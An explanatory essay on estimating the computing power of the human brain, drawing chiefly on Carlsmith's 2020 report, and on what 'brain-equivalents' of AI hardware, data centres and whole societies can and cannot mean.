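# Comparing the computing power of brains, AI hardware and human society

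## Units, brains and what "equivalent" can mean

Comparisons between the computing power of brains and of machines usually take the form of a ratio. Somebody estimates how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need in order to do what one human brain does, and then divides the speed of some hardware (a chip, a data centre, all the AI chips in the world) by that estimate. The estimate for a single brain is the *brain compute*. The quotient is a number of *brain-equivalents*:

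brain-equivalents = operations per second of the hardware ÷ brain compute

Writers then compare the quotient with the population of a city or of the Earth, and some also predict what the hardware will achieve. The mathematician John von Neumann published a figure for the brain in 1958, and roboticists, futurists, philosophers and economists have produced dozens since. The quotient is uncertain because serious estimates of brain compute differ by many factors of ten, and people can also misinterpret what it means.

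### Neurons, operations and memory

The human brain holds roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron picks up signals mainly on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, a spike, travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's end branches and meets other neurons at synapses. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of these. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron towards its own threshold or away from it. Neuroscientists call the size of that push the synapse's weight. Experience alters the weights, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

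This textbook picture follows *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Brains also use slower chemical signals that spread through whole groups of cells, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and non-neuronal cells called glia, which may do more than maintenance. It is unclear how much of this a computer would have to imitate, and even very small nervous systems are poorly understood. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, however, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

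Computer work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a rate, just as distance is an amount and speed is a rate. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Brain compute is a rate, so comparing it with the total work that went into an AI model requires specifying how many seconds of brain activity to count.

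That total is usually the computation used for training. Training means running a model repeatedly on examples while adjusting its internal settings, and it can take far more computation than using the finished model. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A computer fast enough to run a system with human abilities might therefore be far too slow to train one. But developers need to train a model only once and can then copy it. Moravec (1998) already stressed this difference in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noting that animals learn individually, whereas a large computer at the factory could do the learning for a whole line of robots with modest processors.

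A computer's speed depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic, because a processor sits idle if it can't store its data or fetch it fast enough. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, did not have enough memory to store all the synaptic weights (about 10,000 terabytes), so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a problem with moving data in an exchange with the economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to realign two grids of data, and the delays in moving that data held the machine to about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with 20 MIPS for his desktop workstation.

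Moravec thought that memory and speed should stay in proportion, at about one megabyte per MIPS, and he found the same ratio in the brain by assuming one byte per synapse. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures instead assume that memory, communication and everything else are adequate, so none of them alone can show that a particular machine could do a brain's work.

### Forecasts from hardware, and later uses

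For several decades, the main reason for estimating brain compute was to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec began making such estimates in the early 1970s, when he was writing stereo-vision programs on a computer that did about a million operations per second and was far too slow for the job. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. According to his later account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec tried to quantify his disagreement by comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. He arrived at 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of his computer. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* concluded that the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years, and suggested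 that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing to estimate the date when $1,000 would buy that much. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) halved the figure but kept the date.

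| Forecast | Operations per second for one brain | Basis | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | switching operations | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | the retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | the retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |
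| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | neurons × connections × rate | $1,000 of computing, about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | imitating the function of every brain region | $1,000 of computing, about 2023 |

Moravec's forecast dates moved back by about forty years, and the hundredfold rise in his estimate for the brain explains only part of the delay. His first forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and his next assumed the resources of a weapons laboratory. AI received neither, so he ended up basing his dates on when personal computers would be powerful enough. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded his mid-1980s figure of 10¹³, but they were used for other work and did not lead to a machine with human abilities.

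Carlsmith's survey provides a check on the price forecasts. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip much used for AI, cost around $10,000 and did up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. If we crudely count one "calculation" or "instruction" as one FLOP, that was a tenth of Moravec's target, with a decade to go, and 1/2,000 of the target Kurzweil set in 2001, with three years to go.

Kurzweil wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his brain figure would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is correct if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, since a tenfold error then shifts the date by a little over three years. The defence does not carry over to the newer claims about data centres and societies. Kurzweil's 2005 text also gives a second brain figure, 10¹⁹, for a simulation that captures the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection.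 Using that figure instead of 10¹⁶ would delay his date by about ten years, but it would cut the number of brain-equivalents in a given data centre by a factor of a thousand, with no growth trend to offset the difference.

Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec believed that hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Moravec claimed only that computer power set the pace of progress in the conditions of the 1990s. His evidence came from chess, image analysis and the recognition of speech and handwriting, where progress had followed the speed of the machines. Hanson doubted even this limited claim, pointing out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by speed. They had chosen others where they thought the bottleneck was the amount of knowledge in a program. If they were right, faster computers would do little for the rest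 of AI. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but otherwise kept to his view. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Bostrom (1998), combined estimates of the brain's computing power and hardware trends with possible routes to the software, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

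Machine learning changed this dispute, because training uses computation and data to produce software that no one would know how to write by hand. Forecasters can therefore account for the software too, by roughly estimating how much computation it would take to train a system with human abilities. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate for this purpose, to inform work by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account, notes that brain estimates play a different role there than they did for Moravec and Kurzweil. They help to estimate the size of the system that must be trained, and the forecast no longer centers on when brain-sized hardware will arrive.

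Two works from 2026 use brain compute for other purposes. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written at Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems in coming decades may look like candidates for moral consideration. One of his two approaches projects the supply of AI chips and converts a share of it into individuals, giving possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) calculates how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support, and uses the brain as a unit to make the results easier to grasp. With a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, Sharma puts the AI-grade computing in the world's data centres in 2024 at around a million brain-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten, and describes the unit as a yardstick that implies nothing about minds.

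### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Popular versions of the comparison seldom come with such a warning. In June 2025 *The New York Times* posted a news item about a laboratory Meta was planning, devoted to a hypothetical AI system that would exceed the powers of the human brain. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Burnett (2025) asked what "powerful" meant in the post. In physics, power is energy per unit of time. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a large language model on vastly more, so any working model is already more powerful than a brain in this sense, which is no achievement. If "more powerful" means that the system can do more things, the writer has to say which things. If it means that the system is smarter, testing the claim involves all the difficulties of measuring how smart a person is. Burnett concludes that the phrase is meaningless.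 That goes a little far, since each of his readings could be made precise. But each reading needs different evidence, and a reader of the post could not tell which evidence to look for.

"Equivalent to a brain" sounds more technical but has the same defect. By the end of his study, Carlsmith thought it unlikely that talk of the brain's FLOP/s had an agreed meaning, though he had begun by thinking there might be one he hadn't come across. He illustrates the difficulty with a bridge. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and you have only one existing bridge to learn from. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job, and you may become confident that 100,000 are enough. You still won't know the smallest number that would do, because studying one bridge doesn't show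 you the limits of bridge-building. And you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to until whoever is asking explains what they want to know.

Carlsmith sorts the things that people might want to know into four groups.

**Enough to do the tasks.** The simplest reading is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could perform the brain's cognitive tasks. A task is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, seems to have something like this in mind when he rates animals and machines by "the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". The brain offers only indirect evidence about this minimum, because evolution produced one solution and others may need far fewer FLOP/s. Paul Christiano,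 a technical adviser to the project, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that occupy most of its resources, which would make it better evidence, but Carlsmith did not investigate the point. The minimum is also a weak guide to when machines will perform these tasks, because it assumes a perfect programmer, and human programmers may take a long time to write such an efficient program.

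**Enough to do them in a brain-like way.** Requiring the program to resemble the brain's inner workings makes neuroscience directly relevant, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much resemblance to require. A program could copy only the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres and do everything within each by efficient methods unlike the brain's, or it could model every molecule. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* quotes requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and attributes the range to uncertainty about how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Carlsmith cites a figure of 10⁴³ FLOP/s from the same roadmap for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules.

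The brain has no single "algorithm", because the same computation can be described at several levels of detail. Carlsmith gives the example of the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. We can describe how it plays the game in terms of transistors, logic gates or larger functional blocks. All of these descriptions are correct, but each gives a different figure in FLOP/s. Simulating a V100 chip transistor by transistor would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it actually performs, so measuring capacity at that level of detail would give too high a figure for computer chips, the one kind of machine where we can check the answer.

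**Enough for a system that engineers could find.** A third group of concepts counts only systems that some actual process could produce, such as a training method like today's or a search like evolution. Of these, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s used by the first human-built systems that perform the tasks, because it bears on when such systems will arrive. But estimating it requires knowing which research programmes would succeed, with what data and at what cost, which is already a large part of AI forecasting.

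**Analogies with built computers.** Counting the brain's operations per second, as one would a chip's, depends on what the analyst chooses to treat as a basic operation. Many more ion channels open and close in the brain each second than spikes pass through synapses, and nothing in the brain determines which to count. Carlsmith sees more promise in estimating the FLOP/s needed to match the hardest useful task that anyone could program the brain to do. This method gives the right answer for a V100, but using it for a brain requires a distinction between programming the organ and rebuilding it into something else, which Carlsmith does not provide.

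He finds none of the four satisfying and warns that they are easy to confuse. Even careful readers confuse them. The forecasting paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes him as estimating the computation "being performed in a human brain" and reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. But his report states that its estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like FLOPs, and the two numbers come from his judgments about matching the brain's task performance, not from a measured range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. Sharma makes a similar shift, first calling the brain-equivalent a yardstick and later describing one brain-equivalent per inhabitant as roughly "one digital mind per inhabitant".

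### Enough, required, and conscious

Carlsmith's two judgements illustrate the difference between a sufficient computing budget and a necessary one, which matters for every later step. A budget is *sufficient* if some program could do the brain's tasks within it, and *necessary* if no program could do them with less. No figure is both, so the word "equivalent" always needs further explanation. Sufficiency is easier to argue for because one working design proves it, while necessity is a claim about all possible designs.

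Dividing a computer's speed by a figure sufficient for one brain's tasks gives a lower bound on how many brains' work it could do, and dividing by a necessary figure gives an upper bound. Suppose a cluster delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ is sufficient for one brain's tasks. Then the cluster could do the work of *at least* a thousand brains, given the right software and enough memory. If the true minimum were 10¹³, it could in principle do the work of a hundred thousand. Both bounds assume ideal software, so a computer running existing software may fall below even the lower one. For the same reason, Carlsmith could hold that the computers of 2020 covered the estimates he found most plausible, and add that this did not imply human-level AI anytime soon.

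All of this concerns what a system does. Carlsmith excludes phenomenal consciousness, moral status and personal identity from his definition of a task, so a machine could meet his standard whether or not it had them. For tasks that also need a body, he considers only the brain's contribution. Shiller writes about moral consideration, but he does not base his count of digital minds on consciousness either. He defines them by observable traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether such systems have experiences. The amount of computation also does not determine the number of individuals. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster might hold the conversations of a hundred different virtual friends.

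### From one brain to a society

Comparisons with all of humanity add further steps to these. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for dating the "singularity", a period of technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow, to 2045. He predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would by then spend at least 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so each year's purchases would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. He arrived at about the same figure for all living human brains together, counting ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. The world would therefore add machine capacity roughly equal to all human intelligence every year, and by the mid-2040s it would add a billion times as much.

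The multiplication is right. The argument nevertheless passes from a guess about synapses to a price trend, from there to a sum over ten billion people who appear in it only as a number, and finally to a date for the transformation of society. Anyone who meets a claim of this kind can take it apart with a few questions:

1. What does "equivalent" mean in the figure for one brain, and is that figure sufficient, necessary or only a convention?
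2. Is the hardware figure a rate or a total, an advertised peak or a speed reached on real work, and does it refer to training a model or to running one?
3. How many brains does the comparison add together, and how much of their time does it count?
4. What does it assume about how people, or copies of a model, communicate and divide up work?
5. Where does it put the books, instruments and institutions that people think with?
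6. By what steps does a ratio of operations turn into a forecast of discoveries, economic output or dates?

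## Estimating one brain by counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Most estimates of brain compute come from counting events in the brain and multiplying by what it would cost a computer to imitate each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, and in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* he puts more weight on it than on any other. His version depends on an argument about what a program can leave out. Something that happens inside a cell can affect how well the brain does a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced the signalling of every cell could therefore skip most of the chemistry and still do the brain's tasks. He splits the cost into three parts:

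brain compute = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + all other signals

Ordinary signalling includes both the arrival of spikes at synapses and the process that determines when a neuron fires.

### Counting spikes at synapses

An average neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second:

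10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second

Energy limits make these low firing rates plausible, even though some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second (100 hertz, or Hz). Each spike lets charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell then uses energy to pump them back. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), as Carlsmith reports it, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of 0.16 Hz. Even with parameters that all tended to understate the energy used per spike, Lennie got only 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body.

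Recordings from living brains usually show firing rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz, but these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick out active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may seldom fire. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. If 10 Hz is right, Lennie's estimate was too low by one or two orders of magnitude, and the top of the range goes up tenfold. Lennie's main figure also covers only the cortex, while about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Most of those are tiny cells with comparatively few synapses, so a mistake about their firing rate would probably matter less than their number suggests.

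Many older estimates are high because they used firing rates of around 100 Hz. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil similarly assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection. With rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, Bostrom's other numbers would give 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil's would give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The estimates of this type that Carlsmith collected range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Nearly all of them come from multiplying the same few quantities, so their rough agreement is little reason to trust the method.

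The next step is to estimate how much computation each arriving spike requires. One addition may be enough, because a program can add the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. The addition doesn't have to be precise. Estimates of the information held in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would suffice, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

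Real synapses release their chemicals only some of the time, and the current they let through rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce that time course. Carlsmith sets his upper value at 100 FLOP, which covers this and leaves a margin for anything else he may have missed. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, simulating the synapses takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

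### Working out when a neuron fires

Working out when each neuron fires can take roughly as much computation as processing the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 or more. The program processes a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, but it may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second.

How much each update costs depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith uses three:

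- The cheapest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of artificial neural networks. It passes on the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and otherwise gives zero. One FLOP every 10 milliseconds makes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ for 10¹¹ neurons.
- Eugene Izhikevich's model consists of two short equations and costs 13 FLOP per millisecond. That is roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁵ for the brain. It can imitate behaviour that the simplest spiking models can't, such as a cell that fires fast at first and then slows down under a steady input.
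- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic from the 1950s, uses differential equations to follow the currents through several kinds of ion channel. It costs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, so about 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁷ for the brain. In the version used here the cell has no branches, and its voltage is the same everywhere.

Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich figure as a decent default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley figure is probably more than the brain's tasks require. Some of his evidence comes from small circuits whose function biologists understand. In the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the muscles, and unbranched neuron models reproduce these rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties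 could produce much the same rhythm. A program could presumably reproduce the rhythm, then, without copying any particular animal's cells. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that the biological machinery also smooths the transitions between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture.

Simple models also predict fairly well when individual neurons will spike. It is hard to tell how much this success matters, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given neuron's spikes are for. Carlsmith compares it to predicting a conversation from statistics about volume, common sounds and turn-taking, a method that could get a good deal right and still be unable to produce one meaningful sentence.

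### Learning, glia and other signals

The estimates so far assume that synaptic weights stay fixed, but learning changes them. Carlsmith counts the compute needed for learning among the method's largest uncertainties, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. He estimates it from examples. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, requires a backward pass through the network that takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so it roughly doubles the total. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. It might multiply the compute by anywhere from 2 to 30.

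Some forms of learning are so slow that they add little computation. Over two weeks, adult mice replace only 3 to 5% of the small spines on their dendrites where synapses form. Lennie estimates that more than half of the energy used in the neocortex goes on ordinary signalling. If computation roughly follows energy, learning would less than double the computation needed for signalling alone. Carlsmith settles on a range from under 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, with the same upper value as for transmission. One of his experts, Konrad Kording, argued for a higher estimate because the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

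The remaining signals include hormone-like chemicals, the activity of glia, direct electrical junctions, electric fields and perhaps blood flow. Several of these clearly affect behaviour. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes seem to detect when the animal's actions aren't working and then trigger a change of behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that such signals may be important but doubts that they would add much to an estimate of computing power that already covers neurons and learning.

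His reasons differ from case to case. Neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules, drift slowly through the fluid between cells and act on whole groups of neurons, and a neuron may have to fire some 400 times to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each glial cell took as much computation to imitate as a neuron, the total would at most double. One study puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing. The electric fields around active neurons shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and the neighbour typically needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

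The argument is weakest for electrical junctions, which are fast and precise. If a program had to update them every millisecond, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to need less computation in total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, and he acknowledges that this view may reflect old assumptions or the limits of laboratory equipment.

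| Part of the budget | What the program pays for | FLOP | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second | 1 to 100 per arrival | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Working out when neurons fire | 10¹¹ neurons | 100 to 1,000,000 per second each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second | under 1 to 100 per arrival | under 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Other signals | – | – | little extra |

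These rows add up to about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith keeps the rounder 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the limits are too arbitrary for a factor of three to matter. The three matching ranges don't confirm one another, because he started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover most of the complications he knew about. Assuming 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike every two seconds and 10 FLOP per spike gives a single estimate from the middle of the synapse row, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

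### How complicated is a single neuron?

None of the three neuron models in the budget includes dendrites. Real dendrites can do more than add up their inputs, and can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation is needed to work out when neurons fire.

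His highest worked figure for this comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of the cortex, a large type of neuron with an extensive tree of dendrites. They then trained an artificial network to predict the model's response. The successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Its AUC for predicting spikes to the millisecond was 0.9911, which means it had a 99.11% chance of scoring a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Because spikes are rare, a predictor with a high AUC can still predict many spikes that don't occur.

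Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond strongly only when the voltage around them is already raised, so nearby inputs reinforce each other. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell model once the currents through these receptors were removed.

Carlsmith calculates that for each millisecond of simulated time, the first layer of the seven-layer network needs 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps (1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels) and the other six layers together need 3.4 million. He rounds the total up to 10 million. At two FLOP per step and 1,000 milliseconds per second, simulating one neuron takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. His summary table rounds this to 10²¹, which is still 10,000 times the Hodgkin–Huxley figure.

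There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 10²¹ for a brain. The network imitates another computer model, and no one knows how closely that model matches a living cell. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller network might do as well. The multiplication also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, when most are small cells in the cerebellum, though leaving those out would reduce the total only about fivefold. Carlsmith adds a more general objection, that a system that takes a lot of computation to predict can't necessarily compute much itself. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this objection by trying to teach a real pyramidal cell to do something their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a cell could learn that, the case for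 high estimates would become much stronger, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that it could.

Dario Amodei, another of the project's technical advisers, used the shape of dendrites to argue for lower figures. A neuron without dendrites that adds up 1,000 inputs and puts the sum through one nonlinear function would use 1,010 FLOP, at one FLOP per addition and 10 for the function. If the inputs were instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the results combined at the cell body, the neuron could do more interesting things but would use only 1,120 FLOP. Because a tree can't have more branching points than tips, even the most elaborate version would use only about eleven times as many FLOP as the simple one.

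But this assumes that the program already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that it processes an input only when a spike arrives. If the program also had to update the branches every millisecond, adding 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply the estimate by a similar factor.

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) used recordings of large groups of neurons to test how well one neuron's activity can be predicted from the activity of others if each contributes separately. Such a model can't represent a neuron that fires when exactly one of two inputs is active, because that depends on the combination. It is mathematically the same as a simple artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory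 and navigation, 214 inputs accounted for over 90% of the typical neuron's variability. In the mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs accounted for 91%, and in the worm *C. elegans*, five inputs accounted for 62%.

These results support the models that need less computation. The hippocampus recording was divided into windows of 0.03 seconds, and adding up 214 inputs in every window takes about 7,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If all 10¹¹ human neurons were like that, the total would be 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the Izhikevich figure. This conversion is very crude, partly because Lynn's "inputs" are whichever recorded neurons predict best and may have no synapse onto the cell. The model also uses activity from the same window as the output it predicts, while a working simulation has to compute each moment from earlier ones. Lynn did find that the hippocampus models correctly predicted at least 99% of the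 correlations across delays of 0.1 to 10 seconds, so using the same window may not be a serious problem.

Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, objects that a neuron can look simple merely because it is observed too coarsely, much as the coast of Britain measures shorter with a longer ruler. The paper's main example is an imaginary neuron with two branches and three inputs on each. It fires 6% of the time by default, and the probability rises by 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are active together, so inputs affect firing only in combination. A model that ignores combinations captures 55% of the information available about the neuron's output when the observer sees the individual inputs, 81% when the observer sees only the state of each branch, and 99% when the observer sees only a single combined signal at the cell body.

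Part of this objection doesn't apply to Lynn's result. Dehghani's percentages are shares of the information that remains at each level, and they can rise simply because a coarse view has lost most of the information. The 90% for mouse neurons is a share of all the variability in the neuron's output, so it can't be inflated this way. Still, Dehghani is right that a simple relation between recorded neurons doesn't reveal how a cell produces that relation.

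This may not matter for a compute budget, because a program can use the simple relation as long as the whole network still performs its tasks. Testing whether it does requires experiments on networks that perform tasks. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes a design for such experiments, in which researchers can separately vary the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections. If the number of adjustable parameters is fixed, a network with more complex neurons must have fewer of them, and researchers look for the best balance.

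### Time steps and levels of detail

A programming choice changes the estimate even more. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second assumes that a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. Many estimates for brain simulations assume that the program updates every synapse at regular intervals. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. At one FLOP per update, this equals or exceeds the top of his whole range, without counting any extra computation for complicated synapses or learning.

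The spike-based count seems better for estimating what is sufficient, because programmers know how to write such software. A large 2009 simulation of the cortex updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when spikes arrived. Common AI hardware often spends time multiplying by zeros, so a real machine may need more than the spike-based figure. A millisecond is also too coarse for some parts of the brain. Neurons in an owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If every synapse needed updating at that resolution, the total would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, but Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare or comes from combining many less precise inputs.

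The greatest range of all comes from the level of biological detail, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Carlsmith quotes several of their figures:

| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, as an analogue network | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in cells (the "metabolome") | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
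| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Each row estimates the computing power needed for a simulation at a different level of detail, so the range is not mainly a margin of error. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to place the necessary level of detail between the spiking neurons and the metabolome, at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. The individual estimates are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't match the method used elsewhere in the list, which would give 10¹⁵ elements × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

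### Trying the method on a chip

Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power, as Carlsmith illustrates with the V100 chip. He imagines an investigator who doesn't understand how the chip works and counts its smallest visible parts, about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle, at about 10⁹ cycles per second, the investigator would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

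The estimate is wrong because a single transistor doesn't do arithmetic. A V100 performs about 100,000 FLOP per cycle, or one for every 200,000 transistors. Somebody who knew this ratio could correct the estimate, but the investigator can't find it by counting. Simulating a chip transistor by transistor is wasteful in the same way. When programmers did this with the 6502 microprocessor, the simulation ran at about 1,000 cycles per second, a thousandth of the chip's original speed, on a computer running at about a billion cycles per second.

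Neurons may work together in a similar way. Recordings suggest that about ten independent variables can often describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If the other details only help noisy parts produce reliable results, a program could track the ten variables and ignore the individual spikes, and the true requirement could be far below 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says this possibility would be first on his list for further work. However, laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and a brain doing something harder might use more variables.

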